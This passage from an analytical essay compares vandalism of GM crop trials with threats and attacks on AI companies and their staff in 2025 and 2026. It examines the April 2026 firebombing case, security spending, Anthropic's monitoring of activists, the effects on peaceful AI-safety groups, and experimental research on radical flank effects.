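Public researchers seem more vulnerable to vandalism than large companies. A company that tests maize in ten places can lose one field and still have results. In 2008, vandals destroyed about 400 GM potato plants belonging to the University of Leeds, and the university had to abandon the trial (Atkinson, 2008, *Vandalism of GM crop puts British academic freedom under threat*).

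The Commission's 2008 study appears to support this view. Research institutes and universities submitted around half of EU notifications when the new rules began but only 15 per cent in 2007, while the share from large companies rose from about 35 to almost 80 per cent. The study suggests that smaller organisations may have struggled to absorb the cost of vandalism, that regulation had become too expensive for them, or that scientists had become less interested in GM crops.

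But companies cut back first, according to the earlier figures. Between 1991 and 2001 they submitted 65 per cent of notifications and public researchers 16 per cent, almost the same share as in 2007. If those averages held in 1997, large companies submitted about 170 notifications that year and public researchers about 40. In 2003 the companies submitted roughly 20 and public researchers about 30. By 2007 the companies had recovered to about 90, while public researchers had fallen to about 17.

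So companies cut back their trials when they couldn't sell the crops and returned when approvals resumed. Public researchers kept going longer before cutting back, as we would expect if the costs of a trial, including security, mattered more to them than the market did. We can't tell from the figures how much of that later decline was due to vandalism.

Some academics also lost their employers' support. Schier, a German researcher, said that Ziegler and members of an advisory board had threatened to distance themselves from him publicly if he continued his GM trials. He gave up because he "couldn't stand the pressure any more" (GMWatch's *German universities bow to public pressure over GM crops*, a copy of a 2008 news report). Companies that earn money from GM seeds have a stronger reason than universities to keep supporting such work.

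Many of the lost experiments were studies of risk. GMWatch's *More attacks on coexistence trial field* (2007) reports that activists in Germany trampled maize in a government-funded study of how GM and ordinary crops could grow near each other. It was their second attack on the site in two years, according to the same report. At Colmar in eastern France, INRA let a local group that included opponents of GM crops help guide a trial of virus-resistant vines. In August 2010, 65 activists uprooted the vines anyway (*"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond*). It was the second attack on the trial, and INRA abandoned the research.

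The heads of French research institutions later warned that France could not maintain independent public expertise on such risks without controlled experiments (Inserm's *Acquittal of Colmar GMO reapers*). They were defending their own institutions, but when public researchers stop, lawful critics have to rely more on data from companies that want to sell the crops.

Worldwide, public researchers still run field trials. *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops*, co-authored by Kuntz, found 187 trials in 30 countries in 2022 and 2023, most of them run by the public sector. However, the study relied partly on a survey, which academics may have been more willing than companies to answer.

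### Gene-edited crops

The dispute now includes gene editing, which alters a plant's own genes, often without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court decided that the rules for GM crops apply to gene-edited plants. In December 2025 negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to exempt many of these plants from most of those rules. Field trials in the EU still required a risk assessment in March 2026, according to Testbiotech's *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026).

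Testbiotech, a German group critical of genetic engineering, counts about 100 trials of gene-edited plants in Europe since 2016, including those in Britain. An earlier count based on its data included 35 in the EU, all in Spain, Sweden and Belgium (VLOG's *More field trials with plants from New Genetic Engineering in Europe*). Britain has largely deregulated these plants, and Testbiotech complains that the public can now find out very little about the trials there. If the missing information includes the trials' locations, the change may protect them from vandals, but it also makes them harder for neighbours and critics to check.

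Lighter rules have not ended the attacks. After Italy began allowing trials of gene-edited plants, vandals destroyed the University of Milan's rice and the University of Verona's vines, according to Öko-Progressives Netzwerk's *Vandalism and destruction of agricultural research*. French activists had already gone beyond the legal definition of a GM crop. When they ran out of GM trials to destroy, they turned to plants bred with older mutation methods, which they called "hidden GMOs".

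## Threats and attacks against AI companies, 2025 and 2026

Threats against frontier AI developers have mostly been against people. Opponents of GM crops could attack the plants and usually left the scientists alone, but AI research has no equivalent of an open field of crops to attack. The best-documented incidents concern OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

In November 2025, employees at OpenAI's San Francisco offices had to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack them, according to *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise—and it's starting to turn violent* (Nolan, 2026). In April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in July, reported that San Francisco police had responded to several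 threats against employees of OpenAI and another company.

| Date | Incident | Target |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Threat to attack OpenAI's offices | Employees in general |
| 10 April 2026 | Firebomb at Altman's home, then a threat to burn down OpenAI's headquarters | The chief executive, a guard and anyone in the building |
| 12 April 2026 | Possible gunshot near Altman's home | None established |
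| 15 April 2026 | A man in Anthropic's lobby says that an executive will be killed | One executive |
| April 2026 | Alleged online threat by a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name | Employees' children |

Two of these incidents are hard to classify. The man in Anthropic's lobby told a guard he needed to warn someone, so he may have been making a threat or may have believed he was reporting one. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. The job applicant allegedly described his threat as punishment for a theft, so his grievance may have had little to do with stopping AI research.

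The 12 April incident probably wasn't an attack on Altman. The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026) called it the second security incident at his property in three days, but the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) mentions neither Altman nor a motive. After linking their car to a possible shooting, police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun and seized three firearms. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing suggested anyone was targeting his home.

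### The case against the man accused of the firebombing

Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters about an hour after the attack on Altman's home. Federal prosecutors charged him three days later. They allege that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, threw the firebomb, then tried to break into the headquarters and said he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Rodriguez reported for the Associated Press that the firebomb set an outside gate alight. Nobody was hurt.

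A Texas man charged in connection with an attack on an AI company was carrying a document that called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The document listed names and addresses that supposedly belonged to several of them. Prosecutors say that in it he admitted trying to kill Sam Altman and asked others to join him.

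He faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries between five and 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The state charges, listed in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026), include two counts of attempted murder, arson of the gate, attempted arson of an occupied building and several offences involving incendiary devices. WTOP (2026) reports that he allegedly tried to kill Altman and a security guard at Altman's home, and that the state charges carry penalties from 19 years to life.

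His public defender, Diamond Ward, said in April that he had been having "an acute mental health crisis" and that the case was "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026)). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. On 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. Ward said the defence was not pursuing that option for now.

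The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At such a hearing, a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. As of July, therefore, no court had ruled on whether the accused man committed the attack or what he intended.

If Ward is right about the defendant's mental state, the attack is weak evidence of an organised effort to frighten AI companies. Prosecutors say he wanted followers but don't allege that he belonged to a group. His alleged writings about AI could still explain why he chose Altman, because a psychotic person can also be influenced by a real political argument.

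The authorities responded much faster than they had to many attacks on animal researchers. Seven weeks after the arson of David Jentsch's car in Los Angeles, prosecutors had charged nobody. In San Francisco, the federal prosecutor said within days that his office would treat the firebombing as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

### Executives and researchers

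Two of the incidents focused on an executive, and the document attributed to Moreno-Gama concentrated on chief executives and investors. None of the incidents singled out a scientist for a particular line of research, unlike the activist campaigns against Dario Ringach and Nikos Logothetis.

But researchers were among the employees threatened in November, and the job applicant's alleged post could have frightened anyone with children. Such threats could affect more people than an attack on one famous person, but each employee, unlike Ringach, may be able to see their own risk as small.

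The incidents don't yet amount to an organised campaign like SHAC's, and they appear to involve separate people with different complaints. An employer can't end such threats by making a concession, because nobody can call them off, and a researcher who resigned couldn't be sure of being safer.

### How much threats have increased

Liferaft, a company that monitors the web for threats to businesses, found that threats against AI executives and data centres rose sevenfold between the end of February and May 2026. The figure appears in Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026), an Italian article that draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

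We can't tell how serious the sevenfold increase reported by Liferaft was without the starting number of threats, because it could mean a rise from 10 to 70 or from 1,000 to 7,000. The figure also combines threats to people with threats to buildings. Liferaft sells protection against such threats, so it benefits if companies are worried, although that doesn't mean its count is wrong.

The period also includes the attack on Altman's home, which must have prompted a lot of angry talk online. A short burst can dominate this kind of count, as one campaign did in the 2025 figures for harassment of American abortion providers. Liferaft's figure would be more informative if it showed how many people made the threats, how many threatened the same target repeatedly, and whether the count fell again after May.

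Public hostility to AI was widespread before the April attack. Nolan cites an NBC News poll from March in which 26 per cent of American voters had a positive view of AI and 46 per cent had a negative one. In a Gallup poll of young people, the share who felt angry about AI rose from 22 to 31 per cent in a year. Most of these people will never threaten anyone, but their disapproval might make AI companies less attractive employers even if the violence stopped.

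### A theory of who gets blamed

Terrorism researchers who study AI have mostly asked how extremists might use it. A framework published in a counterterrorism journal in April 2026 instead addresses how AI might give people a motive for violence. Its central idea is an "accountability gap", in which so many designers, managers and users contribute to an AI system's decisions that nobody seems to have made the one that harmed a particular person. A worker may lose a job to automation though no executive chose that worker. A program may reject a benefit claim because of choices its designers made months earlier, knowing nothing about the claimant.

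According to this theory, people who can't identify who caused a harm blame someone visible, such as a famous chief executive, or attack a building connected with the technology. The harm may be economic, as when automation destroys jobs while a few companies grow rich. It may come from governments that use AI for surveillance and war or fail to regulate it. It may also be personal, as when a family blames a chatbot for a relative's suicide.

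The theory also holds that AI is changing faster than courts, regulators and welfare systems can respond, so people may conclude that they have no lawful remedy. Under the theory, that belief is the most consistent precondition for violence, and treating ordinary opponents of AI as extremists would be a mistake because it could strengthen the belief.

It also predicts that as executives get more protection, attackers will turn to easier targets, perhaps researchers on open campuses or local politicians. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre said that someone had fired 13 shots into his house and left a note opposing data centres.

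The author acknowledges that the framework doesn't test a hypothesis against a representative set of cases and can't predict when or how often violence will occur. Hundreds of millions of people have the grievances it describes, but fewer than a handful have allegedly attacked anyone. The author therefore argues that the grievances help make violence possible but aren't enough to cause it.

Earlier cases give some reason to doubt that the accountability gap is needed to explain such attacks. It was clear who experimented on Ringach's monkeys, yet activists targeted him, and they targeted Huntingdon's bankers as well. Activists threatened these people because they held them responsible or thought they could be made to give way, so clear responsibility can attract violence at least as easily as unclear responsibility.

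The theory also fits the April attack only loosely. According to prosecutors, the document found on Moreno-Gama concerned AI companies and their leaders. Investigators also found online writings in which he warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. That harm hasn't happened yet, and a person who fears it can easily blame the people running the race. The framework includes this as a separate kind of grievance, in which people act to prevent a future disaster, but the accountability gap does little to explain it.

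The framework is also hard to test because it allows for so many targets, from chief executives to power supplies, that almost any attack would seem to confirm it. A proper test would check whether violence against visible figures is more common when no one is obviously responsible for a technology's harms than when someone is. Researchers would have to choose the technologies to compare before looking at the attacks.

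The prediction that attackers will move to easier targets has better support, since British animal rights extremists seem to have done this after Japanese drug companies obtained injunctions. But a man fixated on one famous executive might not turn his anger on an unknown engineer. If threats did shift from executives to researchers, they would reach the people who do the technical work, and the cases of Ringach and Logothetis would become a closer guide to what might follow.

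### Guards and spending

AI companies have responded mainly by protecting people. *The backlash against Big Tech is getting violent* (Dunham, 2026) reports that executive protection is fast becoming a standard part of pay packages in the technology industry. Il Post reports that companies are spending millions of dollars on protection and now also cover other managers who are prominent or known to have central roles in developing new systems. The French article *« Les gens sortent les fourches lorsque leurs emplois sont menacés »* describes armed guards and says executives have also started keeping a lower profile.

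Some of this protection existed before the attacks. Guards stopped the men who came to OpenAI's headquarters and Anthropic's lobby in April, and prosecutors say a guard was at Altman's home on 10 April. So we can't count every guard at an AI company as a response to the events of 2026. To measure the response, we would need to know how many guards there were beforehand.

Spending on executives' security also became more common at technology companies before the firebombing. Nearly 40 per cent of the leading ones reported it in 2025, up from about 27 per cent in 2021, according to Il Post. Some of the increase may reflect the killing of Brian Thompson, who ran the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024. An Emson College poll taken about a week after his death found that 41 per cent of voters aged 18 to 29 considered the killing at least somewhat acceptable, which would have alarmed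 executives in any industry.

These percentages count companies that reported any such spending, so they don't show how much each one spent. They also cover the whole technology industry, and a company that sells phones or runs a social network may face different threats from one that trains AI models.

For the largest AI developers, the cost of guards is too small to slow research. Nolan reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $30 billion in early April. Spending $30 million a year on protecting its staff would take 0.1 per cent of that revenue. At the rate Huntingdon paid in 2001, about 0.9 per cent, the company would spend about $270 million, which would still be minor compared with the cost of computing power.

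Small companies and university laboratories would find protection harder to afford than the leading AI companies would. Ellis and colleagues say that executives at both large and small technology companies are reconsidering their security. If threats spread beyond the leading companies, security costs could make it slightly harder for new companies to compete, which would concentrate AI research without necessarily reducing it.

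### Protection against theft

AI companies also guard their laboratories against foreign governments and rivals, which might try to steal a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or the methods used to train it. A company might encrypt the weights, monitor its networks and let each employee see only part of a project. It would have good reasons to take these precautions even if nobody had ever threatened its staff, and they are separate from measures such as posting a bodyguard at an executive's home, which don't stop hackers.

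Security against intruders and security against spies overlap in building entry and hiring. Stricter entry checks can keep out both an angry intruder and a spy. Checking applicants' identities might catch a foreign agent as well as someone like the man who allegedly applied to Anthropic under a false name. If a company tightened these checks after April 2026, the date alone wouldn't show which threat it was responding to.

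The same caution applies to secrecy. An AI company that stops publishing the names of the people who built a model may want to protect them from harassment, make it harder for rivals to recruit them, or deny foreign intelligence services a list of targets. An outsider who saw only that the names were missing could easily attribute a commercial decision to fear.

### Signs that the work slowed

Neither Nolan's account of the hostility to AI nor Il Post's account of the threats mentions researchers quitting out of fear, delayed projects, hiring trouble or relocated offices. Both articles are about hostility and security, so they are poor sources on such effects. Someone who turns down a job offer after reading about a firebombing is unlikely to tell a reporter, and the employer may never learn the reason.

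OpenAI and Anthropic kept working after the attack. By 16 April, six days later, OpenAI had released a model for finding software vulnerabilities and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7. These releases show that the attack didn't halt either company. They show almost nothing about whether it affected what the companies' researchers did next, because most of the work on these models must have been done before the attack.

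In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). The researcher cited the danger of AI, so this resignation should not count as a loss caused by threats. In *Nature*'s poll of animal researchers, too, more changed course because of misgivings than because of activists.

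There is more evidence that the threats changed how executives talk. Ellis and colleagues report that executives are reconsidering how they describe their products to an increasingly wary public. Il Post reports that the heads of AI companies had recently begun to play down the dangers and reassure people, after years of predicting drastic and even apocalyptic consequences. Soon after the attack, Altman published a blog post asking people to tone down their language about AI.

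Fear and poor polling may both have contributed to this change, since a company whose product most people dislike has a commercial reason to sound more reassuring. If executives did become less willing to discuss the risks, critics would lose some of their most useful evidence, because a warning from the head of an AI company is harder to dismiss than one from a campaigner. The attack affected campaigners more directly, and safety groups soon faced questions about it.

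Even a substantial effect on staffing would be too hard to detect within a few months. A company with 1,000 researchers that loses 10 per cent of them in an ordinary year would lose about 33 in four months. If threats increased departures by a fifth, it would lose about 40. The number varies by around six from one four-month period to another through chance alone, so the seven extra departures would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. The company's exit interviews might reveal the cause, but it would have little reason to publish them.

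The earlier cases also suggest that people and institutions can hold out for a long time before giving way. Ringach endured a couple of years of harassment, and SHAC needed more than a year to drive away Huntingdon's market makers. The Wall Street Journal's report came only about eight months after the November threat to OpenAI's staff, and no researcher is known to have faced repeated visits at home in that time.

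Researchers could get better evidence by asking candidates who declined offers from AI companies whether concern for their personal safety influenced them, and comparing the answers with those of people who declined similar jobs elsewhere in technology. They could also check whether scientists at the threatened companies now speak at fewer conferences or leave their names off papers. Both studies would need to distinguish fear of violence from shame about the work, because a person who rejects a job for moral reasons may stay away long after the threats have stopped.

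## What the attacks did to lawful AI safety campaigning

The April attack affected campaigners against AI sooner than it could have affected the companies' research. Within days, reporters had linked the accused man to two protest groups, and both had to explain his activity on their online forums.

### How the groups responded

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, uses only legal methods to try to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extreme risks from AI. Stop AI, a much smaller group in the San Francisco area, also rejects violence but favours civil disobedience, and police have arrested members who barricaded OpenAI's doors. Holly Elmore, who leads a separate organisation called PauseAI US, told Goldman (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026) that she had expelled Stop AI's two founders because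 they wanted to break the law.

All these groups condemned the firebombing. The Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day (*FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home*, 2026). PauseAI reports in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the accused man had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. He had no role in the group and attended no events. After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages, as the group usually does when it bans someone, but stopped because investigators might need them.

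Stop AI said the man joined its forum several months before the attack and asked whether he would be banned for talking about violence. The group told him he would, and he stopped posting. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum but, if the prosecutors are right, did not dissuade him from violence.

The man whose alleged threat led OpenAI's employees to shelter in November 2025 was one of Stop AI's founders. In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, the group said that he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him, told the police and warned the security staff of major AI companies. This may have helped protect the companies' employees and also the group's remaining members, since the British police had concentrated on SHAC organisers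 who did not condemn attacks.

### What the violence cost them

Elmore was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. When she landed, people asked her about the suspect, and she told Goldman that she then had to go back and forth between lobbying and "this horrible event". She also felt that people were smearing her group by linking it to the attack. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, said some members were anxious about being associated with the attack, though she thought it made nonviolent organising more important.

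The November threat probably did more harm to Stop AI. Goldman writes that the group's momentum "unraveled" after its founder disappeared. The host of a podcast about AI risk withdrew an interview with the founder and a documentary about the group that had received about 60,000 views. Stop AI had only four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, so it could not easily absorb such losses.

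These accounts come mostly from the groups' own leaders, and none of the groups has published figures for lost members, donations or meetings. The publicity might also have brought in recruits. Membership records from before and after each incident would show which effect was larger.

### Who blamed the warnings

Some of the most prominent accusers worked for the AI industry or the government. NonZero Newsletter reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, linked the attack to the dark outlook of "the Doomers", a hostile name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, pointed to the title of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An essay on Garry's List also blamed newspapers and politicians for giving such views credibility. OpenAI's official statement was more careful than Lehane's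 comments. KRDO reports that it rejected violence against anyone, whichever "side of the debate they belong to".

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communication researcher who wrote the Techdirt essay, has made the most detailed case. She says Elmore has never advocated violence, but argues that repeated predictions of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody tells them to commit violence.

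Most people accept that force can be justified to stop a killer, so someone whom campaigners persuade that a few named executives will soon kill everybody may conclude that force is justified against them. The campaigners reject this conclusion, but they supplied the premise that makes it tempting. Stop AI's missing founder had said that letting OpenAI build superintelligence was equivalent to allowing the murder of the people he loved. The other founder wrote in 2024 that if society treated AI developers in proportion to the danger, many would be shot. An extremism researcher writing for Tech Policy Press draws a parallel with the Islamic State and some far-right groups, whose members believed that the approaching end of the world, or of the current system, suspended ordinary moral rules.

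The reply is that a true warning is not incitement. Suppose an engineer reports that a dam is about to burst and a frightened resident attacks the dam's owner. The engineer did not urge the attack, and everyone downstream would be worse off if she had kept quiet. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the case that SHAC's American organisers cited in their defence. The argument for violence also depends on the premise that violence would prevent the disaster, and Yudkowsky has argued at length that it would not.

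Gizmodo points out that AI executives have issued many of the same warnings. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes Elon Musk saying in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writing in January 2026 that humanity "needs to wake up". If such warnings lead to violence, the companies share responsibility with the campaigners, which makes Lehane's complaint harder to accept from an AI company.

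The dam example is a better response to the charge of incitement than to a complaint about wording. A campaigner can say that AI may kill everyone without calling its developers murderers, and can explain in the same speech why attacking them would fail. These choices don't weaken the warning if it is true, and they matter more if it is wrong or stated with more confidence than the evidence allows.

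Nobody has measured how much apocalyptic language raises the risk of violence. The effect on a typical listener must be tiny, but it can still matter when the audience is large. PauseAI argues instead that peaceful groups reduce the danger, because without them desperate people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, partly supports this. He told Goldman that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups.

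### Anthropic's monitoring of activists

In September 2026 Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. The article relies mainly on a job advertisement and a podcast interview. The advertisement was for someone to identify and investigate threats "including geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism" and attempts by foreign states to target AI companies.

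In the podcast, recorded in 2025, an Anthropic security manager said a contractor had given the company about an hour's notice that a protest would start early. Anthropic then took an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. Another manager said the goal was to move towards "predictive and preventative" work. The magazine, not Anthropic, called this approach "pre-crime".

Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, but in July it had told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to notice escalation early. The Journal reported that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to police.

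The evidence shows that Anthropic watches for protests near its executives and counts activism among the subjects its analysts investigate, but not that it kept files on peaceful campaigners or gave their names to the police. The April attack can't explain the whole system, because the podcast came first. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* criticizes the company for monitoring people exercising their First Amendment rights, but that amendment restricts the government, not private companies.

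One case shows how a report to the police can go wrong. Anthropic told San Francisco police that a user had told Claude he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights", but the company refused to show them the messages. The man later said he had been joking, and police did not arrest him. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy with Anthropic, because a company that stays silent could face liability if a crime follows. He added that as AI companies become more hated, they will feel more pressure to report people who shouldn't be targets.

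Lawful campaigners could be deterred even if Anthropic never reports any of them. A job advertisement that lists activism alongside terrorism gives a cautious person a reason to stay away from a protest. Anthropic could reduce that fear by stating what information it collects on peaceful critics and when it shares it with the police.

### The radical flank effect in experiments

Lehane and PauseAI disagreed about who was responsible for the violence, but both assumed it would hurt the peaceful groups' reputation. Experiments on other movements show that violence might instead help peaceful groups.

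For *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with American participants. In the first, 1,116 people read about an invented animal rights group. Some read that it held marches and teach-ins, and others that it blocked traffic, threw animal blood over streets and delivery trucks, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it.

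People who had read about the radical tactics rated the moderate group 5.25 on average on a seven-point scale, while the others rated it 5.01. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, used invented climate groups. The radical tactics this time were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderates was 73.15 on a 100-point scale after the radical tactics and 69.31 after the peaceful ones.

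These effects are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations each, or roughly a seventh of the typical spread in people's answers. If we picked one person at random from each group in an experiment, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly only about 54 per cent of the time.

Simpson and colleagues attribute the gain to contrast. People who lobby and march look more reasonable beside people who throw stones. Radical tactics produced the effect, while radical demands made no clear difference to support. The radical groups lost support in both experiments.

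*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants, on how extreme tactics affect the movement that uses them. Participants read about or watched protests by groups including animal rights, Black Lives Matter, anti-abortion and anti-Trump activists. The extreme protests included blocked highways, vandalism and inflammatory language. Support fell for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five.

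Participants, even those who already sympathised with the cause, saw the extreme actions as immoral, felt less connected to the protesters and so identified with them less. Feinberg told Dolan (2020), in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*, that extreme protests against Donald Trump made participants more willing to support him. Activists don't seem to expect these reactions. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a pilot survey of 121 activists in which all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and the activists generally thought it would win public support.

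### How both results can be true

Feinberg and colleagues measured support for the movement that used extreme tactics and for its cause, while Simpson and colleagues mainly measured support for a separate group that didn't use them. Someone who reads about a firebombing could condemn the attacker, become less sympathetic to restrictions on AI and still think better of PauseAI because it looks sensible by comparison.

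The results conflict on support for the cause itself. Simpson and colleagues found no drop in support for broader aims, such as climate policy, whereas Feinberg and colleagues usually found one. A moderate group may therefore gain some supporters even as support for its policies falls.

Contrast also depends on people seeing two groups instead of one. Simpson and colleagues warn that the effect they found could shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that radicals and moderates belong together. Some commentators tried to do this after the April attack, and PauseAI published its account of the accused man's 34 messages partly to stop them. Contrast was more likely among Simpson's participants than among the public. The participants read about two clearly separate groups within minutes of each other, while many Americans probably first heard of PauseAI in a news story about the suspect.

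The experiments also involved much milder acts than attempted murder. The radicals in them belonged to organised groups, while prosecutors haven't alleged that the man accused of attacking Altman's home acted for any group. The four-point rise in support that stone-throwing produced in a climate experiment therefore can't be assumed to apply to PauseAI.

### Studies since 2024

Newer research, nearly all of it about climate protest, has not settled the matter. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) found the effect outside the laboratory by surveying 1,415 people in Britain around a campaign by Just Stop Oil, a group known for blocking roads. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation.

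Other experiments found no benefit for moderates. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave participants invented newspaper articles about protests at a British university and against fracking in the United States. In the second experiment, the radicals lost support and the moderates' gain was not statistically significant, according to Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support*. A much larger French experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, compared a march, an office occupation, a transport blockade and damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the group and for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and a more moderate group did not benefit.

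| Study | Participants | Group using extreme tactics | Separate moderate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | 3,399 in six experiments | Lost support | Not studied |
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | Lost support | Gained 0.24 points out of 7 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | Lost support | Gained 3.84 points out of 100 |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 455 | Lost support | No significant gain |
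| *Extreme Protest Tactics*, France | 8,001 | Lost support | No gain found |

The evidence that extreme tactics harm the group using them is much stronger than the evidence that they help moderate groups in the same movement. The French result deserves particular weight because the sample was large and representative, and the researchers registered their plan in advance.

Evidence about support for the cause itself is more divided. A survey experiment by Joly and others found that people disliked obstructive climate protests but did not significantly change their support for the activists' goals. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) concluded in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* that the group had not turned the British public against the country's climate targets, though its effect on support for the climate movement was less clear. Research by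 Nylund and colleagues, covered by Anthropocene Magazine (2025), found that extreme protests raised concern about the climate while reducing support for the activists.

However, press attention does not guarantee that a group's arguments are heard. Newspapers mentioned Just Stop Oil far more often than its moderate rivals, but databases most often filed the articles under civil unrest and crime. The Daily Mail used the term "eco-zealots" in 792 of 2,506 articles that mentioned the group. PauseAI had a similar experience in April, when reporters wanted to discuss the suspect instead of the legislation Elmore wanted to talk about.

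The effect may also be brief and differ between political camps. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. In the 30 days after heavier coverage of a radical group, articles became more favourable to the moderate group Fridays for Future than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Comments in left-leaning outlets also became more favourable, while those in right-leaning outlets became less favourable. The gains did not last.

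### Polls before and after April

Americans were uneasy about AI before the firebombing, as the NBC News poll from March showed. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* reports that 73 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a good long-term effect on jobs, compared with 23 per cent of the public. Platformer described a survey in which most voters thought that AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would mostly harm people.

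No pollster appears to have published results from asking the same questions about AI regulation, or about violence against AI companies, shortly before and after 10 April. Social media reactions are a poor substitute for such polling. Roytburg (2026), in *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house*, describes a generational divide, but people who post about an attack are not a representative sample of their age group.

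Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people, one before the attack and one after, would probably have detected a change as large as the one in Simpson's climate experiment, but its cause would have been hard to identify. In the same week as the attack, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it described as too dangerous for public release, according to Fortune (2026). A rise in support for regulation could have come from that announcement instead.

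### Lawful pressure in the same months

Lawful pressure on AI companies grew after the attacks, and some of it came from their own employees. On 28 July more than 1,100 of these employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the call. Amodei proposed legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture",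 meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

Other critics objected to Amodei's own company, Anthropic. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The organisation objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories included both safety researchers and people who wanted AI to develop faster.

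There is no evidence that the violence caused any of this. The employees' letter came more than three months after the firebombing, and AI's rapid progress in the meantime gave the signatories an obvious separate reason to sign. To credit the attack, we would need more than the order of events, such as signatories saying it had changed their minds or drafts showing its influence.

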